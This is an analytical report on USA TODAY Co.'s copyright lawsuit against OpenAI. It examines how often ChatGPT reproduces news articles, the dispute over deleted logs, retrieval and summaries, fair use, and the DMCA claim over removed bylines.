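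That low figure may reflect OpenAI's safeguards more than what GPT-4.1 had memorised, because a safeguard can hide memorised text from users without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, researchers gave GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) and models from two other companies further training on an ordinary writing task. The models then wrote out as much as 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books when given only descriptions of the plot. The further training used different authors' work, so the text must already have been in the models' parameters.

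Exact matching also misses some copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites newer research in which models produced near-verbatim versions of works that nobody could extract word for word. If a model reproduces a paragraph but changes "said" to "stated", the output fails an exact-match test, but a judge comparing the texts might well find copying.

These findings don't show how much of the Des Moines Register a model has memorised. A bestselling novel exists online in many copies and thousands of quotations, while a local article may appear on only one or two websites. A 2024 study by Joshua Freeman and colleagues, one of the few to test news articles, found that OpenAI's models reproduced memorised articles less readily than models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic, and that memorisation rose markedly in models above 100 billion parameters.

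### OpenAI's count of 24 in 20 million

OpenAI relies on a different kind of evidence, which is what real users received. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles in the news plaintiffs' cases and found 24 verbatim reproductions. That is 0.00012 percent, or 1.2 per million. The longest reproductions that OpenAI mentions ran to 29 and 43 words. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts arrived at similarly small rates:

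| Expert's client | Share of conversations | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| The New York Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

These rates were not all calculated from the same number of conversations. One match in 20 million conversations would be 0.05 per million, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger collection. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations. Those 108 million are probably the 20 million sample plus 88 million older conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered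 OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs that predated its filter against reciting protected text.

Even if all 68 reproductions came from the older, unfiltered logs, the rate there would be under 0.8 per million, lower than the 1.2 per million that OpenAI's expert found in the sample. This is surprising, because one would expect more recitation in unfiltered conversations. The experts may have counted differently. Retrieval could also explain the difference, since the sample includes conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web and the older logs do not. If some of the sample's 24 reproductions were text that ChatGPT had just fetched, its rate for memorised text would be below 1.2 per million.

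The choice of denominator matters more than these details. The 20 million conversations cover everything people use ChatGPT for, including recipes, homework and computer code, and most of them gave the model no occasion to reproduce an article. A better denominator for the publishers would be the conversations that touched on their journalism. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers' expert expected 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant material. If that estimate was right, 24 reproductions would be 2 to 12 percent of the relevant conversations.

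The total number of copies also matters, because each infringing copy can support a claim, however rare such copies are. The sample came from tens of billions of logs, according to National Law Review. At a rate of 1.2 per million, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions, most of them probably no longer than a sentence or two. OpenAI has the stronger argument on market harm, because a reader is unlikely to cancel a subscription over a one-in-a-million chance of seeing 30 words of an article.

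OpenAI's expert searched only for the articles at issue in those cases. Nobody has published a count for the Arizona Republic or the other 18 newspapers. The sample also leaves out ChatGPT's business customers and the software developers who connect their programs to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI reports a similar result in related lawsuits by book authors. It says no more than 0.00007 percent of conversations recited their books, typically a few dozen words at a time, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

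Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 answers and found no reproductions. This suggests that the typical article is unlikely to be reproduced this way, but the result is statistically compatible with up to 0.4 percent of articles being reproducible. That would be about 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles that PPC Land says are at issue. The expert also collected only about 96 answers per article. Even if all 96 had been attempts at the same passage, a passage with a *p* of 0.001 would have had only a 9 percent chance of appearing.

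In another test, OpenAI's expert used more than 9,400 prompts designed to force a model to recite 19 articles and recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average. Experts for the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts and had access to models that OpenAI has not released. According to OpenAI, they partially reproduced fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles and recovered an average of under 4.4 percent of the text from each. In an 800-word article, 4.4 percent is about 35 words.

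These percentages are small, but they apply to huge collections. The Times is suing over about 6 million articles, and 2.6 percent of those would be about 157,000. An average can also combine a few articles that the model reproduced nearly whole with many that yielded a single sentence. The Times attached 100 examples of long passages from GPT-4 to its original complaint, and OpenAI has said the newspaper manipulated its prompts to get them. The experts' results fit both accounts, since this kind of recitation seems to take effort and to be possible for a minority of articles.

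### The fight over the conversation logs

In July 2026 the five news plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations at all. In their sanctions motion, they accuse OpenAI of destroying logs it had a duty to keep and of concealing tools that could have searched them (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They argue that they originally wanted 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million because OpenAI told them a larger search was impractical.

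OpenAI had to preserve relevant evidence after the Times filed its complaint in December 2023. The publishers say that it then deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted or had held in a temporary mode, and nearly all the records of what its models wrote for developers. It also compressed tens of billions of other conversations into an unsearchable form. In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery, ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs that it would otherwise delete, but the publishers say the deletions continued.

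Some of the deleted conversations were among the 20 million that the parties had agreed to sample. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced more than a million sampled conversations because they had been deleted, and another 731,402 after a processing error. They put the total at 10 percent of the sample, but that counts the 731,402 as 5 percent of 20 million, when it is under 4 percent. They also argue that the replacements left too few conversations involving retrieval. When OpenAI first handed over the sample in December 2025, it had blacked out passages in more than 19 billion places, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version in January 2026, a week before fact discovery ended.

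The replacements alone could not hide widespread recitation. If 2 million of the original conversations were missing and contained recitations at ten times the rate of the rest, restoring them all would raise the overall rate from 1.2 to about 2.3 per million. The deletions outside the sample could matter more. People who use temporary chats or delete their history may use ChatGPT differently from everyone else, and no one can now measure that difference.

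The dispute about search tools centres on Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort that began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and dealt with models reproducing protected text. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025, OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco stated under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that Monaco's testimony in April 2026 contradicted this, and that OpenAI already had searchable collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations with personal details removed. The public version of the motion blacks out most of that testimony, so outsiders cannot compare the statements.

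In *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (Wang, 2026), the court found that OpenAI had not sufficiently prepared Monaco, its chosen witness on recitation and Project Giraffe, for the first round of questioning. It also found that the pattern of objections during that session, and Monaco's resulting answers, had obstructed and delayed fair questioning. Neither finding establishes that OpenAI hid or destroyed evidence, which the publishers still have to prove.

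They want the court to exclude the sample, find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" recitation and use of their articles, tell the jury so, and award them their legal costs for the dispute. A federal judge can tell a jury to assume that destroyed electronic records were unfavorable to a party only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Without that intent, the rules allow milder remedies if the loss harmed the opponent's case.

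OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading users' privacy, O'Brien and Noveck reported. In its August response, the company called the motion an attempt to "rewrite history" and an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. OpenAI also maintains that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025. The publishers reply that, if so, OpenAI had buried the data in an earlier production while telling the court that releasing it would violate users' privacy.

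Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that Wang first responded by asking for a briefing schedule. The sanctions motion was still pending in September, when the publishers sought summary judgment. They left their claims over ChatGPT's answers out of the part of that request directed at OpenAI, saying those claims had to wait for the sanctions ruling. PayAuthors notes that OpenAI's October 23 brief still relied on the 24 reproductions.

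A sanction would apply only in the news plaintiffs' cases, so USA TODAY Co. would have to ask for its own. Its law firm, Rothwell Figg, already knows the dispute because it also represents the Daily News. But OpenAI had to keep evidence for the new case only once it should have expected a claim from USA TODAY Co., and OpenAI could argue that this was long after December 2023.

### Whether OpenAI answers for its users

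If ChatGPT recites part of an article, a court has to decide whether the copy was made by OpenAI, which ran the model, or by the user who prompted the output. In a similar case in 2008, the Second Circuit held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the copies on a remote video recorder, because they chose what to record. If a court treated ChatGPT's users the same way, the publishers could lose part of their direct infringement claim over its answers. Their alternative is vicarious infringement, which would make OpenAI liable for its users' copying.

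To hold OpenAI vicariously liable, the publishers would first need to show that a user infringed. Someone who has ChatGPT reproduce three paragraphs for private reading might have a fair use defence. Infringement would be easier to show if a user republished the text on a website.

The publishers would then have to show that OpenAI had the right and ability to control what the user did. Their case on this element looks fairly strong, because OpenAI sets terms of use, can close accounts, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their answers. The same safeguards also help OpenAI show that recitation is rare. The publishers would not have to prove that OpenAI knew about any particular infringement.

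Direct profit is the harder element to prove. Courts ask whether the infringing material draws customers. In a 1963 Second Circuit decision, bootleg records drew shoppers to a department store, which took a percentage of the record seller's sales and was liable for the bootlegs. OpenAI collects the same subscription fee whether or not ChatGPT recites an article. If only about one conversation in a million contains a recitation, the publishers will struggle to show that people pay for ChatGPT to get recitations. They would do better with evidence that people use it to read the news without paying for newspapers, though much of that use involves summaries, which may not infringe.

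Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) highlights *Cox v. Sony*, in which record companies sued the internet provider Cox over customers who shared music illegally. The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision limited internet providers' liability for contributory infringement, a separate doctrine based on helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. The Court decided that a provider is not liable just for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. The provider must have intended the infringement, for example by encouraging it or by offering a service designed for it.

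The ruling does not directly affect USA TODAY Co.'s claim, because the Court had declined to review the part of the case about vicarious liability. It may help explain why the publishers pleaded vicarious infringement and not contributory infringement, which has become much harder to prove against a general-purpose service. But in 2024 the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states threw out the vicarious verdict against Cox because the company earned the same monthly fee whether or not its customers infringed. Judges in New York don't have to follow that decision, but OpenAI can make the same argument about its subscriptions.

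### Whether the model itself contains a copy

The copies discussed so far are files in a dataset or text on a user's screen, but the model itself may also contain copies. US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work and "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", directly or with a machine's help. A hard disk can hold a copy of an article even though nobody can read the article by looking at the disk's magnetic patterns, and the same may be true of a model's billions of parameters. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue on similar grounds that a model contains a copy of whatever it has memorised.

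A Munich court took this view on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT produced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and do not store particular texts. The court decided that the lyrics were reproducibly present in the parameters, which made the models copies under German law. It also found that users were not responsible for the answers. The court held that a European exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the exception covers copying for analysis and memorisation goes beyond that. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

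A week earlier, on November 4, the High Court in London ruled for Stability AI in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about training, which took place outside Britain. It argued instead that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

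The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges considered where the lyrics that the model could reproduce were coming from, while the London judge found that the model in that case held none of the claimant's works. Both decisions are consistent with the view that a model contains copies only of the works it has memorised. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in a May 2025 report, saying that whether a model contains copies depends on whether it has retained or memorised substantial protected expression.

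Neither ruling binds a judge in Manhattan, and American courts have said little on the question. In 2023 a California judge called it "nonsensical" to treat Meta's Llama models as adaptations of the books in their training data, but in 2024 another allowed artists to pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion itself infringed their work. Few stories from the Courier Journal are repeated across the internet as the famous songs in the Munich case were, so to show that a GPT model contains its articles, USA TODAY Co. will probably have to test them one at a time, using tests like those the news plaintiffs' experts ran.

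If the model's parameters were found to contain even some of the articles, OpenAI would arguably have made a new copy of those articles each time it loaded the model onto another server. Such copying, years after OpenAI collected the training data, would weaken any defence that the publishers sued too late. The finding would also strengthen the publishers' request that the court order the models destroyed.

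## How ChatGPT looks up and summarises news, and what that does to readership

A model's parameters cannot contain this morning's news, so ChatGPT has to find an article and work from it when someone asks what happened today. This part of the lawsuit most directly concerns the publishers' commercial worry that people who get the news from ChatGPT will stop visiting the newspapers' websites. It also lets the publishers sue over articles much newer than anything in WebText.

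### From a question to an answer

ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out in November 2022. In early 2023, OpenAI added a browsing service, which it has called Browse with Bing, Browse and ChatGPT Search at different times. OpenAI described how the service worked in its September 2026 motion for summary judgment against the news plaintiffs.

Suppose a water main bursts in Detroit, the Free Press publishes an article about it, and an hour later somebody asks ChatGPT why Maple Street is closed. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds context. In OpenAI's example, a user asks when MoMA, the New York museum, opens today, and ChatGPT includes the city and the date in the query. ChatGPT sends the query to a search engine, which was Bing in the version OpenAI describes, and receives a list of pages with a short snippet from each. It uses the snippets to choose which pages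 to open.

ChatGPT then requests those pages from the newspapers' servers, much as a browser would. It picks out the passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on while it writes, including the user's question and the earlier conversation. Each token of the answer then depends on both the retrieved passages and the model's parameters. According to OpenAI, users never see the passages themselves, the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in the answer, and the answer links to its sources.

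When ChatGPT looks up a news article, it may copy the text at several points: in the search snippet, the fetched page, the passage placed in the model's context, and the answer, if it repeats any of the wording. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is separate from pretraining and works on an article published minutes ago.

Many of the disputed copies may be short. OpenAI says that over 96 percent of the copies the news plaintiffs attribute to browsing were only Bing search results with a snippet, and that it never requested the pages themselves. If so, ChatGPT went to the newspaper's website for less than 4 percent of them, and the publishers' best examples probably come from that group.

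OpenAI's description covers the versions in the earlier cases, and GPT-5.6 may search differently. Sidney Stein, the judge overseeing those cases, has kept newer models out of them. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) put on hold the publisher Ziff Davis's claims about GPT-5 and eight other recent models.

### What Exhibit B would have to show

According to PayAuthors, Exhibit B to the complaint contains the GPT-5.6 answers that the publishers offer as proof that ChatGPT retrieved and reproduced their articles. Retrieval should be easier to prove. If an answer describes an event that happened after the model's cutoff date and links to the Tennessean's article about it, ChatGPT almost certainly used the article or a search snippet from it. To prove reproduction, the publishers have to compare the answer's text with the article's.

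The low recitation rates in the earlier cases are weak evidence of how hard it is to get retrieved text out of ChatGPT. A model can rarely recite a long passage accurately from memory, but it can almost always copy one that is in its context. The main barriers to copying are OpenAI's training and filters. The prompts still matter, because an answer to "what happened at the school board last night?" would be better evidence of ordinary use than an answer to a request for an article's full text. But a reader without a subscription might plausibly ask for the full text, and would be less likely to write the elaborate prompts that researchers use to extract memorised books.

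If GPT-5.6 retrieved USA TODAY Co.'s articles in 2026, after the company had started blocking AI crawlers, OpenAI may have bypassed the block, or the text may have come from somewhere else, such as a search engine's snippets or another website that carries the company's stories. An outside source would weaken any charge that OpenAI ignored the company's refusal, but it would not by itself excuse copying the text, since the same copyright applies wherever OpenAI found the article.

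Rothwell Figg, the publishers' law firm, also distinguished between memorisation and retrieval in an earlier case. The Daily News plaintiffs' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) separates works that the models memorised from works that they present to users as "synthetic search results".

The USA TODAY complaint goes further, alleging that OpenAI trained its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them. This would have happened after pretraining, when developers train a model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. If raters preferred a complete summary to a short reply with a link to the article, the model would learn to write complete summaries. OpenAI's instructions to its raters could resolve much of the question of whether this happened, and the publishers can request them in discovery.

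Whether ChatGPT links to an article does not determine whether it infringes copyright. The allegation matters more for market harm, as evidence that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to replace visits to news sites. OpenAI can reply that a model trained to restate articles in new words copies less of their expression, which is what copyright protects. It can also point to the links in ChatGPT's answers, though these help a newspaper only if people open them.

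### When a summary infringes

A summary infringes if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the article. Because a news article mixes expression with facts that anyone may use, courts in New York apply a test that they call the "more discerning observer": they set the unprotected material aside and compare what remains. Suppose the Free Press article began like this:

> By the time the city found the valve, Maple Street had flooded and Rosa Diaz had carried her neighbour's cat up two flights of stairs. The pipe was 94 years old, and the city had planned to replace it in the spring.

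A close summary might read:

> By the time the city found the valve, Maple Street had flooded and Rosa Diaz had carried a neighbour's cat up two flights of stairs. The 94-year-old pipe was due for replacement in the spring.

A loose one might read:

> Maple Street is closed because a 94-year-old water main burst and flooded it. The city planned to replace the pipe this spring.

The close summary never repeats more than eight words in a row from the article, so a search for long identical passages would miss it. But it keeps the river image, opens with the same two details and follows the reporter's order throughout. It is a fact that Diaz carried the cat, but the reporter chose to begin with it. The publisher would have a reasonable claim over this summary, although a judge might think three sentences too little if the article ran to forty. The loose summary uses almost nothing from the article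 except the facts.

Both summaries tell the reader why the street is closed, so the loose one could reduce visits to the Free Press as much as the close one. Much of the publishers' difficulty with summaries is that copyright would give them no remedy for visits lost to a loose summary.

Stein has ruled on summaries twice. In April 2025 he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's "abridgments" of its articles infringed copyright. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the center cannot bring the same claim again in that court. Stein reasoned that two works are not substantially similar if "their only similarity concerns general or underlying facts and ideas". The summaries also differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

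The second ruling, in October 2025, went against OpenAI. Book authors had complained about ChatGPT's summaries of their novels and its outlines for possible sequels, and OpenAI argued that these were like the news summaries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Stein disagreed, but left the question of fair use for later. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) explains that he found a reasonable jury could consider the answers about George R.R. Martin's work substantially similar to it because they took its setting, plot and characters. Banner Witcoff's *Authors’ Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* quotes him applying the more discerning observer test.

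The law professor Matthew Sag criticised this decision in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, arguing that it makes short summaries of popular fiction very likely infringing unless fair use applies, and that it endangers thousands of Wikipedia pages. He later filed a brief supporting fair use for AI training. Whether or not it is right about fiction, the ruling does not contradict the earlier one. Martin invented the events in his novels, so even a plot summary can take something original, whereas a reporter does not invent the events in a news story.

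Two other New York decisions help the publishers on close summaries. In November 2025 Colleen McMahon, another Manhattan judge, refused to dismiss a claim by a group of news publishers against the AI company Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries". She thought some of the examples might copy expression as well as facts. In 1999 the Second Circuit ruled against Comline, a company that sold English abstracts of articles from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. The court rejected fair use and found that most of the contested abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' structure and wording so closely. OpenAI correctly cites that case for the principle that anyone may summarise and reprint facts, but Comline lost most of the case.

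USA TODAY Co. will have a stronger case over some kinds of article than others. A two-paragraph report of a football score has little expression to copy, while a long investigation or column has far more. A summary that keeps the longer article's structure and best phrases could infringe without quoting a full sentence. The publishers have to compare each article with ChatGPT's answer, which is slow work across 19 newspapers.

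### The fair use dispute over retrieval

Even the loose summary required copying the article, because ChatGPT had to fetch it before extracting the facts. OpenAI therefore needs a defence for the copying inside its systems, whatever appears in the answer.

OpenAI presents browsing as separate from pretraining, with its own purpose and fair use argument. The separation makes technical sense, and it also protects the more valuable half of the business, because if a court ruled against retrieval, OpenAI could keep its models and either buy licences for its search feature or change how it works. The US government takes a similar approach in its statement of interest of September 1, 2026, a filing that sets out its view in a case between other parties. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the government wants courts to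 assess fair use one use at a time, and Sag notes that the government distinguishes training from any infringing answers that come later. A judge could accept these distinctions and still rule against retrieval.

On the first factor, purpose, OpenAI describes Browse as a research tool that finds pages, extracts facts and writes something new. OpenAI relies on cases about copying a work to reach unprotected material inside it. In 1992 the federal appeals court in California allowed the games company Accolade to copy Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Chicago said a company could copy a protected database if that was the only way to get the property tax data out of it.

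According to PayAuthors, the news plaintiffs answer that retrieval has the same purpose as the article, which is to deliver news to readers. They rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by someone who also licensed pictures to magazines. The Court decided that the first factor favoured the photographer because the two pictures served much the same commercial purpose. The comparison fits retrieval better than pretraining, because Accolade wanted to make games, while someone who asks ChatGPT why Maple Street is closed wants the news that the Free Press reporter wrote the article to deliver.

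The second and third fair use factors are less contentious. The second, the nature of the work, helps OpenAI because published factual articles get weaker protection. On the third, the amount copied, the publishers stress that OpenAI took whole articles, while OpenAI says that only limited excerpts reach the model and hardly any of the wording reaches the user.

The two sides differ most on market harm, where OpenAI relies mainly on the Second Circuit's 2015 Google Books decision. Google had scanned millions of books and let users search them and see short snippets, which the court found to be fair use. The court accepted that a snippet might sometimes satisfy a reader who would otherwise have bought the book, but reasoned that this would mostly happen when the reader wanted a fact, which the author does not own. OpenAI argues that, by the same reasoning, any visit a newspaper loses because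 ChatGPT supplied a fact does not count as market harm.

The argument is strong, but Google Books had limits that ChatGPT may not share. Google blocked parts of every book from view and showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or collections of short poems, because a single snippet could give readers all they wanted. A short news article is much like a dictionary entry in this respect. The court also emphasised that users could not assemble snippets into a useful substitute for the book, whereas ChatGPT writes its answer so that the user need not look elsewhere.

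Later cases with more similar facts have gone against news aggregators. In 2013 a court rejected the fair use and implied licence defences of Meltwater, a clipping service that copied extracts from Associated Press stories. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, which let clients search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes, although the court thought the service somewhat transformative. Both companies delivered the original words or pictures, so the cases are good precedents for the publishers if Exhibit B contains long copied passages, but much weaker ones if it contains loose summaries.

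One of OpenAI's best arguments about training does not apply to retrieval. OpenAI says the works in the earlier cases are "literally, old news": over 95 percent of the Times articles at issue came out before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981. A model trained on a 1975 article probably doesn't take readers from the Times. But retrieval is most useful for new articles, which newspapers depend on for subscriptions and advertising.

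OpenAI also claims an implied licence for browsing, and the facts support that claim better than they do for GPT-3. OpenAI announced the browsing crawler's name and explained how to block it. The training crawler has a different name, so a publisher could block one and allow the other. OpenAI says The Times then took nearly a year to block the browsing crawler. It argues that the judge in Meltwater's case assumed robots.txt could only allow or block all kinds of crawling together.

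USA TODAY Co. can answer this more easily than the Times can. It was already refusing OpenAI's crawlers in 2025, so OpenAI could hardly infer its consent in 2026. How it refused them may matter for a different claim. Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of circumventing a technical barrier, which the DMCA forbids, by ignoring robots.txt. Stein dismissed the claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". A server that refuses to send the page is closer to a technical barrier. But robots.txt is still evidence that the publisher objected, which is all the publishers need to defeat an implied licence.

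### The Wikimedia Foundation's position

On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, asked to file an amicus brief supporting neither side in the earlier cases. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). Eight days later, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

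Wikimedia's reasons come from how Wikipedia is licensed and edited. Its open licence lets anyone copy articles if they credit the source and pass the text on under the same terms. If retrieval is fair use, OpenAI doesn't need permission, so those conditions don't apply and ChatGPT can use Wikipedia's text without credit. If it isn't, OpenAI can still use the text for free but has to meet the conditions. Wikipedia also depends on readers who become editors, so when people stop visiting, it loses potential editors as well as page views.

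Wikimedia disagrees with the publishers on some aspects of retrieval. It argues that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law at all. If a court agreed, the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring the articles would fail. Wikimedia also warned that an extreme decision in either direction could threaten the open web, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026).

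The brief carries some weight because Wikimedia concedes something to each side. It is still advocacy, and Rijo questions Wikimedia's assertion that the parties had not explored retrieval deeply. Rijo also noted that when OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs the next day, Wikimedia's was not among them. The news industry's brief makes no such division. The News/Media Alliance filed it with the National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI* describes the publishers' suits as covering both training and real-time answers.

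Wikimedia's distinction would produce a different result for USA TODAY Co. than for Wikipedia. The company's newspapers offer no open licence with easy conditions, so OpenAI would have to negotiate and pay for the articles, stop using them, or keep its use within whatever a court still allows.

### Whether ChatGPT takes readers from newspapers

In April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) accepted diverted readers and lost subscriptions as real injuries when it let some DMCA claims proceed, but it was assuming that the publishers' allegations were true. The evidence that ChatGPT has actually diverted readers is much weaker than either side's confidence suggests.

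OpenAI's evidence comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. Goldfarb used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the websites of the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, and found no effect. There was too little individual data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so Goldfarb examined their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised this work without producing their own measurement.

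Following individuals is a better design than comparing a website's traffic before and after ChatGPT, because total traffic also changes with elections, wars and changes at Google and Facebook. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, and they may do so just as they are becoming more interested in news, which would hide any loss of readership it causes. Most ChatGPT use also has nothing to do with news, so a large effect on the few people who use it to follow current events could disappear in the average. PPC Land reports that the public versions of the filings redact traffic figures, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how small a loss Goldfarb could have detected.

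The publishers may not need a better study. PayAuthors reports that they argue OpenAI must disprove market harm. The Second Circuit placed that burden on the Internet Archive in 2024, when it ruled against the organisation for lending scanned books. A judge who finds the evidence inconclusive could therefore count that against OpenAI, if the harm is a kind that copyright recognises.

Referral figures measure how many people go from ChatGPT to a news website. The analytics company Similarweb estimated in 2025 that ChatGPT sent news sites just under 1 million visits in the first five months of 2024 and more than 25 million in the same months of 2025. It also estimated that monthly visits from search engines to news sites fell from a peak of over 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion over the year to May 2025. ChatGPT's roughly 5 million visits a month in 2025 replaced less than 1 percent of that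 loss.

People also click links in AI answers less often than links in search results. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, reported early in 2025 that AI search engines and chatbots sent readers to websites at a rate about 96 percent below that of Google search. TollBit has a commercial interest in that finding, but one would expect a low rate from a product that answers the question itself. In Meltwater's case, the judge treated a click-through rate of 0.08 percent as evidence that the service replaced the articles. An unclicked link isn't always a lost visit, however. Some people who ask ChatGPT about Maple Street would otherwise have opened the Free Press website, but others would have asked a neighbour or not looked for an answer.

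### Separating ChatGPT from Google

Google, which is not a defendant, is a more likely cause of most of the recent decline. In May 2024, it began showing AI Overviews, which are summaries written by its own models, above ordinary search results across the United States. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their nearly 69,000 Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of the pages with a summary and 15 percent of those without. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of the pages that had one.

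Pew observed what people did, which is better than asking them what they remember, but it did not assign the summaries at random. Google shows summaries more often for full questions, and people who type a question may be less inclined to click anyway. Some of the gap between 8 and 15 percent would probably exist without the summaries.

In January 2026, the Reuters Institute published data from the analytics company Chartbeat on more than 2,500 news websites. Visits to these sites from Google search fell by about a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. The data have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the fall came from AI Overviews.

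The timing is also more consistent with AI Overviews than with ChatGPT as the cause. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, which found that blocking AI crawlers reduced large publishers' traffic, also found a moderate decline in news traffic after August 2024. By then, AI Overviews had been running for three months and ChatGPT was nearly two years old. OpenAI didn't open ChatGPT's search feature to paying users until the end of October 2024. This evidence is circumstantial, and the two causes can overlap. When someone switches from Google to ChatGPT, newspapers also get fewer visits from Google, and referral data alone would record this as a loss from Google.

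USA TODAY Co. reports audience totals for its whole network each quarter. These totals combine many newspapers and every source of visitors, so they can't be used to isolate ChatGPT's effect on the Arizona Republic. The company's server logs would be more useful because they record where visits come from and which articles people open. The company could compare local stories that ChatGPT had summarised with similar ones that it had not, or look for a change after the company started blocking OpenAI's crawlers in 2025. If readers came back to the blocked articles, that would be some of the best available evidence that people had been using ChatGPT instead of visiting the site, though the earlier study of blocking found that visits fell.

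## The claim that bylines and copyright notices were removed

Besides copying, the publishers accuse OpenAI of removing the details that show who wrote and owns an article, in breach of section 1202(b) of the DMCA. To win on this claim, they do not need to show that ChatGPT took readers from their newspapers. Most courts also do not require a publisher to register a copyright before suing under section 1202, so the claim can cover articles that the publishers could not otherwise sue over. A local newspaper may have thousands of unregistered stories, and each violation carries its own damages.

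### What section 1202(b) requires

Congress wanted to stop people from taking an owner's name off a digital file and passing the file around. Besides an article's title, byline, copyright notice and terms of use, the statute protects links to that information, which matters here because ChatGPT's answers often link to their sources. To win on removal, a publisher has to prove that:

- its article carried copyright management information;
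- the defendant removed or altered that information;
- the defendant did so intentionally;
- neither the copyright owner nor the law authorised the removal;
- the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

New York judges usually list four elements for this claim and leave out authority, which comes from the statute's opening words. OpenAI could still raise the issue by arguing that an open web page implied permission.

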